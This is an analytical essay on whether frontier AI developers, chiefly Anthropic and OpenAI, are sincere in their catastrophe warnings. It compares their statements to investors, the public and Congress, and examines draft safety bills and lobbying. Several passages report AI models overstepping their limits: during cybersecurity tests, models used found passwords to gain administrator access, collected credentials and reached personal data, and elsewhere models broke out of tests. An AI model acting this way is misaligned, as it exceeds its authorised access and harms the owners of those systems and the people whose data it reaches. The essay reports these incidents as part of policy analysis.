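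That warning is weaker than what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has told the public. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. The prospectus's sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed in full, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and goes on to say that advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic gives no probability in the sentence and does not say that it shares the concern. Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

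The law partly explains the wording. Nobody can dispute that people have raised concerns, but "We think there is a one in four chance" would be an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can create liability if the company doesn't hold it or hides facts that undercut it. Congress has protected listed companies' forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. A lawyer would therefore probably remove Amodei's odds whether or not Amodei believed them, so a prospectus is better evidence of what has happened at a company than of what its founders fear.

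Anthropic was frank about past events. Mills reports that it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic also admitted that people had got around its safeguards, and Nolan noted its warning that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. These disclosures match Amodei's statement in September that Anthropic had had incidents of its own. But they are weak evidence of sincerity, because hiding known incidents is dangerous for any company. In 2019 Facebook paid the SEC $100 million for describing misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it knew that misuse had occurred.

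Anthropic put the benefits first when it addressed investors directly. Its website for share buyers opened with faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. In the video for its roadshow, a company's presentations to investors before a share sale, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said that the company had to manage the risks carefully. The founders likewise told shareholders in their letter that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good". Amodei had already published a long essay on the benefits of AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, so the message to investors was not new.

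Anthropic gave investors a milder warning in its roadshow than it gave the public. This counts against one motive that critics allege, that the company warned of catastrophe mainly because fear attracts investors. If that were the motive, the roadshow would have been the best place to repeat the warning in its strongest form. The milder version fits a company that regards its warnings as a problem for the share sale, but it also fits one that had already gained all the attention it needed and now wanted to sound safe.

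### A procedure for comparing audiences

An outsider can make the comparison with a table that has one row for each claim and one column for each audience.

1. Write each claim as a single sentence, and keep claims about what a model can do apart from forecasts and requests for new rules.
2. Under each audience, enter what the developer said and when, including any probability, any date by which the harm might come, and any remedy.
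3. Mark a pair of cells as a contradiction only if no single set of beliefs could make both statements honest. If one audience simply got less, mark an omission.
4. For each difference, ask whether it makes the developer look better to the audience that heard it.

The table below applies this to Anthropic, with the audiences other than investors combined in one column to save space.

| Claim | What Anthropic told others | What it told investors | Result |
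|---|---|---|---|
| AI could destroy humanity | Public: 10 to 25 percent | Possible without proper safeguards | Omits the probability |
| Rogue agents could do harm at scale | Public, September 2026: perhaps within 6 to 12 months | Possible | Omits the date |
| AI could help make biological weapons | Senate, July 2023: a substantial risk in two to three years | Its best models have abilities that could help | Match |
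| AI is speeding up AI research | Public: a reason to slow down | Necessary to keep up with rivals | Conflicting remedies |
| Developers should slow down | Public: yes, together | Overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier | Tension |
| Safeguards work | Customers: safety is a reason to buy Claude | Safeguards are incomplete, and people have got around them | Depends on the wording of the marketing |

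No row is a clear contradiction, but the one on AI research comes closest. Amodei's first reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to help build its successors. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making that process the core of the business plan, with Anthropic losing to its rivals if the process failed. A person could honestly believe that the process is both dangerous and commercially unavoidable, as the race argument implies, but Anthropic still asked the public to support slowing it and investors to pay for it. In Anthropic's favour, it told prospective shareholders on 10 November, before the sale, that it had met its own danger threshold for AI research.

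The row on slowing down has a similar explanation. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), a Reuters report on a September draft. The company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. This didn't contradict the essay, which asked all companies to slow down together. But an investor who read only the prospectus might not have expected the six-week training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November.

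Reuters found an omission that is not in the table. Anthropic told the public in September that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research computing during one sample week that July. In its draft prospectus, the company called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns unclear, but did not disclose how much it spent on them.

Four of the table's five differences make Anthropic look better to investors than its other statements would, and the one on safeguards does the opposite. Suppose such differences favour a sincere developer 60 percent of the time and a strategic one 80 percent of the time. The sincere figure is above half because lawyers remove odds and dates from an honest company's prospectus too. The likelihood ratio for four out of five is then (0.6⁴ × 0.4) / (0.8⁴ × 0.2), or about 0.63, which lowers a 50 percent belief in sincerity to 39 percent. The true change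 should be smaller because the differences aren't independent, as one team of lawyers probably shaped all of them.

A developer may also omit harms that it rarely discusses with anyone. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, compared the prospectus with his register of 103 AI risks. He found that Anthropic listed harms only as potential costs to itself. The prospectus mentioned people's overreliance on AI once and never mentioned their loss of skills. This supports the complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from existing harms, although a prospectus is about shareholders' losses and would leave out many harms to other people anyway.

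### OpenAI's missing column

In June, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also filed for a share sale, but confidentially. In the industry newsletter *AI*, Parekh (2026) expected the sale in 2027. Until the prospectus is published, outsiders can compare OpenAI's statements to governments and the public only with what has leaked from its dealings with investors.

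On 23 September 2026 Sam Altman, Amodei and an executive from a third AI company briefed the UN Security Council. Altman mainly warned that AI might advance too fast for people to follow or to intervene. According to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that a catastrophic risk of 10 percent, 1 percent or even 0.1 percent would be unacceptable. He also said that developers should not train a model without a very strong argument that humans could control it, and that OpenAI had slowed down voluntarily before and would do so again. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he proposed a set of global standards as the remedy.

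If a 0.1 percent risk is unacceptable by Altman's standard and OpenAI keeps training models, it must believe either that those models carry less risk than that or that it is breaking its own rule. If it believes the risk is lower, its estimate is at most a hundredth of the lower end of Amodei's range, though Amodei was estimating the risk from AI as a whole, not from one company's next model. An observer could learn more by asking Altman for his estimate than by listening to another speech.

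Altman also told the council that companies must not make hasty decisions because of competition. The clause about rivals in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is compatible with this because it is conditional, but a diplomat who heard only the speech would not have expected such a clause.

OpenAI's April memo to investors had a different emphasis from its promise to diplomats to slow down. The lines that reached the press presented its larger computing capacity, which would let it go faster, as an advantage over Anthropic. Again, the two messages don't contradict each other.

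OpenAI's prospectus will allow a better test. A promise to stop training without waiting for rivals threatens future revenue, so shareholders would need to know about it. If OpenAI means what Altman told the council, its risk factors should plainly warn that it may halt or delay a model for safety even if competitors continue. If the risk factors mention only that governments might impose a halt, the promise was probably meant only for diplomats.

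### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Outsiders usually cannot see a company's internal communications, but the FTC can demand them. In 2023 it sent OpenAI questions that resemble the procedure above. According to *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a summary by the law firm FKKS, the agency asked for all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about its products' abilities, everything it had told people about their risks, and its research on how well consumers understood them.

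In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

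The demands do not show that either company deceived anyone, but the internal records they seek could help in judging sincerity. Private estimates of danger far below the public ones would be strong evidence of strategic alarm, while private estimates far above them would mean that the companies had been too reassuring. The FTC is better placed to punish false reassurance than alarm, because a customer who buys a product on a false promise of safety has an ordinary consumer complaint, whereas the First Amendment protects an essay asking for regulation as political speech. The agency also operates under a president who has called the warnings a hoax.

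### Warnings that cost nothing

Anthropic risked little by including its most frightening sentence, because Section 11 makes a company liable for leaving a danger out but not for listing too many. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. If a danger it had failed to disclose later pushed the price to $50, buyers who still held those shares could claim up to $33 on each, or about $32 billion in all. A warning greatly weakens such a claim. Amodei's public odds made omitting it even riskier, because a buyer's lawyer could have asked why the chief executive told everyone but the shareholders. A strategic company in Anthropic's position would almost certainly have included the warning too, so its presence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

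The warning did not visibly hurt the sale either. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share, and that the price closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading. Investors had heard the warnings for years, so they probably learned little from the sentence.

Companies outside the AI industry also write such warnings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC by over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. The companies most often named legal and competitive risks, and many passages were generic or gave few details about how the company was addressing the risks. Once nearly every filing mentions AI risk, a mention will reveal little about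 the company that wrote it.

Before the filing, a commentary on the site The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger of extinction as a risk of liability, regulation and damage to its reputation, because securities law assumes that the worst outcome is financial. Anthropic mostly did so, though it kept the word "existential". It also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Someone harmed by Claude could quote the essays to show that Anthropic knew of the danger. A warning there can therefore cost the company money, while the same warning in a prospectus saves it money, which gives the essays some value as evidence of sincerity.

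### When consistency proves little

A company can tell everyone the same false story. Its communications team will check the chief executive's speeches against the prospectus, and its lawyers will insist on this before a share sale. Suppose a sincere developer's statements to different audiences match 80 percent of the time, and a strategic developer's match 70 percent of the time. For someone who starts out 50 percent confident that a developer is sincere, a match raises that confidence to only 53 percent, while a mismatch lowers it to 40 percent. The test is therefore better at catching a careless strategic company than at clearing a sincere one.

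Differences between statements made at different times can mislead in the opposite way, because honest people change their minds. A chief executive who puts the risk at 10 percent one year and 25 percent the next has tripled the odds, from 1:9 to 1:3. Evidence three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one would justify that change, and a summer in which AI agents broke into other companies' servers might provide it. An observer should first compare statements made within a few weeks of each other. If the statements are further apart, the observer should check whether the speaker acknowledged the change and gave a reason that was new at the time.

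What developers tell officials in private is the hardest to check. American lobbyists must report the subjects they lobby on and how much they spend, but not what they say. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a post on a forum about AI risk, alleges that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark talks about alignment in public but, in meetings with officials, differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists on the danger of smarter-than-human AI. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, from another forum, makes the related allegation that Anthropic opposed particular oversight measures while keeping a public image of supporting oversight. As proof, Samin invites readers to ask the officials. That is the right check, and it would work best if officials from several governments compared notes, which could expose a developer that softened its warning in private.

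## Would the rules it asks for bind the developer or mainly its rivals?

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, giving outsiders a rare look at what a developer asks of lawmakers in private. A draft law reveals more than a speech because it has to specify which companies must obey, who checks them, and who can stop a dangerous product. A company that believes its own warnings should want rules strict enough to restrain itself, while one that uses warnings for advantage should want rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

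### Why a company might ask for regulation

The charge of regulatory capture draws on the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries generally seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $1 each and gives ten companies $10 million each. Each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, but few customers would spend a day fighting over a dollar. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where trucks competed most directly with the railroads.

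Steven Salop and David Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a company can profit from a cost it also bears. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI company $10 million a year, whatever its size. A company with $5 billion in revenue pays 0.2 percent of it. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and $4 million in profit would lose $6 million a year, so it closes or sells itself. If the large company sells a billion units a year, the rule costs it one cent a unit. Once the start-ups are gone, it may be able to charge three cents more per unit, which would bring in $30 million a year, three times what the rule costs it. For the company to profit, the price it can charge must rise by more than its own average cost.

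If the same rule exempted businesses earning less than, say, $500 million, it would give the large company no advantage, because the start-up would pay nothing and stay in the market. A fee set as a share of revenue would also remove most of the advantage, because the large company would pay 250 times as much as the start-up. The way a rule spreads its costs is therefore better evidence of a company's motive than the company's support for the rule.

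Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) why self-interested rules often come with a moral argument. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed the legal shops for a day. Politicians could quote the Baptists while also pleasing the bootleggers. A frontier developer may play both parts, since it can sincerely fear the danger and also sell more once the rule takes effect. Evidence that it profits from the rule therefore doesn't show that its fear is insincere.

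A draft executive order that leaked from the Trump administration in November 2025 blamed state AI laws on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. When Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for much stronger federal powers the following June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

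### Four questions for any proposal

Most of what matters for motive can be read from a proposal's text by asking four things.

1. Who falls above the threshold? A rule that reaches small companies can drive them out, and one that covers only the largest can't.
2. Who already complies? A rule costs a company only what it adds to the company's existing practice.
3. Who can stop a release? Paperwork is cheap for a rich company, but a regulator who can keep its best product off the market is a real threat to it.
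4. What other law does it override? A mild national rule that cancels strict state ones can leave a company freer than before.

The answers are evidence of motive only when a company had a choice. If Congress would pass only a mild rule, a sincere company might well ask for one too.

### The bill that leaked

In June 2026, four months before the leak, Amodei set out Anthropic's general position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared advanced AI to aeroplanes and asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wrote that until 2025 the company had asked only for transparency, because nobody yet knew what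 form the risks would take, and rules written too early might have added paperwork while missing the real dangers.

The leaked draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold drew the attention of David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but that the bill as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

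Sacks has a point, because a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations that only giants could cross when it was first proposed will later catch well-funded start-ups. A chip of the kind that trained the models of 2023 and 2024 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take one chip roughly 7 million hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million. If computing gets a third cheaper each year, the cost falls to about $4 million in three years. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A revenue test like California's would answer most of Sacks's objection.

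A developer's motives are harder to judge when it already follows the rules it proposes. Anthropic already assesses its models' risks, publishes reports on them, and gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees, so a law requiring these things would add little burden. A strategic company would favor such a law, but so would a sincere one, which presumably adopted the practices because it thought they worked. Support for the law is therefore about equally likely from either kind of company.

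Anthropic's leaked draft bill asks for less than the company already does. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that independent evaluators would have to check each developer's models. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and the developer could pay them if the fee was the same whatever they found. An evaluator that discovered an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

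Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and finds a dangerous flaw 90 percent of the time, and another charges $1 million and finds it 30 percent of the time. A company that wants only a certificate hires the cheaper one. The ban on payment by results doesn't help, because the company also decides whom to hire next year. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories polluted less. Amodei's June essay included a similar safeguard, under which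 the government would authorise and inspect private evaluators and hold them to set standards, but the draft left it out.

### Who could stop a model

Safety advocates objected most to the draft's rules on blocking a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm to the developer, its users and the public.

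Anthropic took these numbers from California's SB 53, where they define the disasters that a developer must plan for and report on. A high figure there only keeps minor matters out of the reports. Under the draft, the government could intervene only above these thresholds, so a model that threatened to do $900 million of damage and kill 40 people would stay on sale.

The word "imminent" in Anthropic's bill may matter more than the numerical thresholds. In September Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is far above the bill's $1 billion threshold, but a judge could reasonably find that a harm expected next summer is not imminent. The bill might have prevented the government from acting on the warning of Anthropic's own chief executive until it was nearly too late.

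Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that under Anthropic's bill the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and the department would have to make its own detailed case separate from anything an evaluator had said. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noticed that the draft directs the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale.

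Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, though he agreed that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the court procedure to those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down at once and argue in court afterwards. He thought the Commerce Department's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June showed that the government could already do this in practice, but only in an improvised way that damaged trust in American technology.

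That shutdown suggests a motive that has little to do with rivals or danger. The department had switched off Anthropic's best product for nearly three weeks, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Hashim read the bill as Anthropic protecting itself against a capricious executive branch, and Mowshowitz thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. A sincere company with that history might well want a judge between itself and the department. Suppose it would write such a clause with probability 0.4, and a strategic company would with probability 0.8. Someone who was 50 percent confident that Anthropic was sincere should then drop to 33 percent.

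Other parts of the draft count in Anthropic's favour. Hashim judged the draft better than the main bill in Congress on companies' security, models that escape containment, and the risks of automated AI research. Those clauses would have applied immediately to Anthropic, whose own models had broken out of tests and were speeding up its research.

### Whose laws it would cancel

Preemption, the overriding of state law, is the main thing large technology companies want from Congress. One national rule is cheaper to follow than fifty state rules, which also helps start-ups. But a weak national rule could replace strong state ones.

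Anthropic has taken a fairly consistent public position on federal limits to state AI regulation. In June 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, calling it "too blunt" (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, 2025). A year later the company urged Congress not to block state rules unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026).

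The leaked draft would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights. Hashim names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws it would have displaced. Anthropic had supported all three. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin concluded that it probably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Cimino replied that the draft left the government's other national security powers and its export controls in place.

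The draft also gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would have needed another act of Congress. This was the clearest mismatch between the draft and Anthropic's forecasts. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027, and a company that expects change on that scale within a year or so has a strong reason to want a law that regulators can update.

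### Too weak and too broad

Sacks says the bill reaches too many companies, and the safety advocates say it restrains Anthropic too little. Both can be right, because a low threshold combined with weak powers to stop a release would put a fixed cost on small companies and almost none on large ones. A leading company free to write the rules to its own advantage would choose something close to that.

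The cost depends on how strict the audits are, so the two complaints partly offset each other. If evaluators compete on price, as Bullock expects, a start-up earning $20 million might pay $1 million for a certificate, or 5 percent of its revenue, which it could probably survive. If Congress addresses Bullock's concern by licensing strict evaluators at $5 million, the start-up pays 25 percent. Stricter audits therefore need a higher threshold or public funding to avoid shutting out newcomers. A bill that makes only one of these changes may justify the other side's objection.

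Raising rivals' costs is also a poor explanation of the draft as a whole. A company with that aim would have demanded licensed evaluators inside every laboratory, since Anthropic already has them and its competitors would need to arrange them. The draft placed only light demands on those competitors. It more closely resembles capture as Stigler described it, in which an industry obtains a rule that is comfortable for all its large members.

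### The promised revision

Anthropic first defended the text. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Within days Cimino conceded that the wording on preemption was not precise enough and promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He also said that it was probably time to reconsider the $1 billion and 50-casualty threshold. Amodei's ideas about slowing development, he said, were too new for the company to have put into legal language.

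On 30 November, a few weeks after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside each company. The law would limit how fast AI could improve itself and how fast the whole industry advanced. The government could block internal training as well as commercial release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

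These principles fix much of what critics disliked in the draft. In early December Amodei went further in a reply to a critic on X, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) translated in full. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as a complete bill and that the draft's preemption clause was too broad. He wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor that states can build on, and that Anthropic would support state and federal bills that fit its principles.

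The promise by itself is weak evidence of sincerity, because a company caught with an embarrassing draft would promise changes whether it was sincere or not. The timing weakens it further, since the election had made strict rules more likely and a company gains by helping to write a law it can't prevent. Anthropic's response to the next real bill will be better evidence. If a bill sets a federal floor and lets states go further, and Anthropic lobbies for it against its competitors and despite the inconvenience to its own lawyers, that would be evidence that the promise was sincere.

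One part of Amodei's programme would bind only rivals. He wants the United States to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching China, keep Chinese users out of foreign data centres, and crack down on rivals who distil American models. These measures may well be right, and they support his argument that democracies can slow down without losing their lead. They would also protect Anthropic's prices from cheap Chinese competitors, so a sincere developer and a strategic one would both ask for them.

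Conservative critics were unimpressed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described Amodei as again asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on all frontier companies. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose sharply that day. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, but prices move for many reasons, and Amodei's essay also announced a training delay that should have pushed the price down.

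### The other bills

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that is the main federal rival to Anthropic's draft. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June.

| Measure | Outside evaluators | Effect on state laws about frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | Required, but they certify themselves | Overrides them and stops states from suspending a model |
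| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Required, with standards and licences | Overrides them |
| California's SB 53, signed 2025 | Not required | Is one itself |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed 2025 | Not required | Is one itself |
| Massachusetts proposal, 2026 | Required every four months | Would be one |

The June draft also had an expiry date, which Anthropic's critics might have wanted in the company's bill. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* reported that the draft assigned compliance checks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, and authorised $300 million for it over the same three years. LawAI called the draft the best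 attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written, because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

SB 53 and RAISE are mainly transparency laws. They require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence of sincerity, because it was already publishing such plans when the laws passed. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, was a harder test because it would have let the state sue a developer before any disaster. In 2024 Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove much of that power, and after they amended the bill, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic therefore went further than its main competitor, but it had first argued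 for less enforcement against companies like itself, an approach Amodei calls pragmatic.

The Massachusetts proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over it. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this split, since Anthropic already has evaluators on site and the new duty would burden it least, but a sincere supporter of outside checks would also back the bill. However, the draft federal bill Anthropic was circulating in Washington would have overridden state laws on third-party evaluation, including any that Massachusetts passed. Supporting a state bill as a second best while waiting for a federal one makes sense only if the federal one is stronger, and Anthropic's draft was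 weaker on third-party evaluation.

### What the money is for

Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on lobbying, while Meta spent more than $26 million. Campaign contributions are larger, and they are easier to interpret because donors choose a side. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

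Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and candidates who favour them. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's policy proposals. The February gift is about 0.06 percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year, too little to be a real sacrifice. But it shows that the company sincerely wanted rules and was willing to antagonise powerful investors and the president's allies to get them.

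A donation can't show the donor's motive, since a bootlegger would also donate to the campaign for Sunday closing. A better clue would be how the recipients behave when their interests and the donor's diverge. Hashim cites Bores among the critics of the leaked draft, which suggests that at least some of the politicians on Anthropic's side of the campaign are not working for Anthropic.

### Limits that developers would agree among themselves

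Amodei's September essay asked companies in democratic countries to coordinate on how fast they advance. On the day he published his five principles, Brockman and Sam Altman proposed their own plan. As The Next Web described it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and a company could pass each limit only by showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would change over time. The plan only appears to conflict with Brockman's donations, because an agreement among laboratories is quite different from a state law that someone else writes and enforces.

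Whether such a limit favours the leader depends on what it restricts. Suppose the leading company's models are twice as capable as a rival's by some measure. The leader doubles its score every six months and the rival every four, so the rival catches up after a year. Limiting everyone to one doubling every six months would preserve the leader's advantage indefinitely. A cap on the level of capability would erode it, because the leader would reach the cap first and have to wait while others caught up. Amodei has asked for a limit on the rate at which capabilities advance, and Altman and Brockman for limits on the level. If Anthropic is ahead, as the critic David Karpf thought in September, each proposal suits the company whose leaders made it. Both therefore deserve close scrutiny, although either might reduce the danger.

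A required wait before developers can use a new model to help build the next one is less convenient for the leader, whose models speed up research the most. Whom the rule binds depends on the length of the wait. A legal minimum of 14 days would require nothing new of Anthropic, which has already adopted that wait. A minimum of 60 days, the low end of what Amodei has recommended, would bind Anthropic as tightly as any other developer.

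The companies also disagree about how to measure capability. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three words before seeing them. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.25, so the perplexity is 1 / 0.25 = 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

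Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would then restrict one way of building a dangerous model but not this one.

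Kaplan's objections are technical, and outsiders can check them by comparing models' perplexity with their capabilities. His motive is less clear, since any company would prefer a measure that makes it look less advanced. But Kaplan also published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the problem with OpenAI. Competitors and regulators can hold Anthropic to those figures, and a company that only wanted to defeat the plan could have avoided publishing them.

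Agreements among developers to limit releases do worst on the question of who can stop one, because the members judge one another. Sacks called the idea a cartel, and cartels usually restrict output to raise prices. An outsider could tell a safety agreement from a cartel by checking who verifies the limit and who can join. An agreement would be hard to use for fixing prices if licensed evaluators enforced it and newcomers could join on the same terms.

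### When Philip Morris asked for regulation

Tobacco offers the best-documented case of a company asking for strict rules on its own dangerous product. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States, publicly supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for most of the 2000s. Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, fought the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which Congress passed in 2009, and opponents nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act.

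They had reasons. The law restricted advertising, which smaller brands need more than famous ones do. Cigarettes introduced after February 2007 needed the FDA's permission, while older ones could stay on sale. The FDA could not ban cigarettes altogether or require companies to remove all the nicotine. But companies paid for the system in proportion to their market share, so Philip Morris paid the most.

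Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied internal records that litigation had forced Philip Morris to release. In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), they found that the company saw regulation as a way to gain legitimacy, present itself as socially responsible, and improve its position in lawsuits. Outsiders could not have learned this from the company's speeches. The records that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded from AI developers could similarly reveal their motives.

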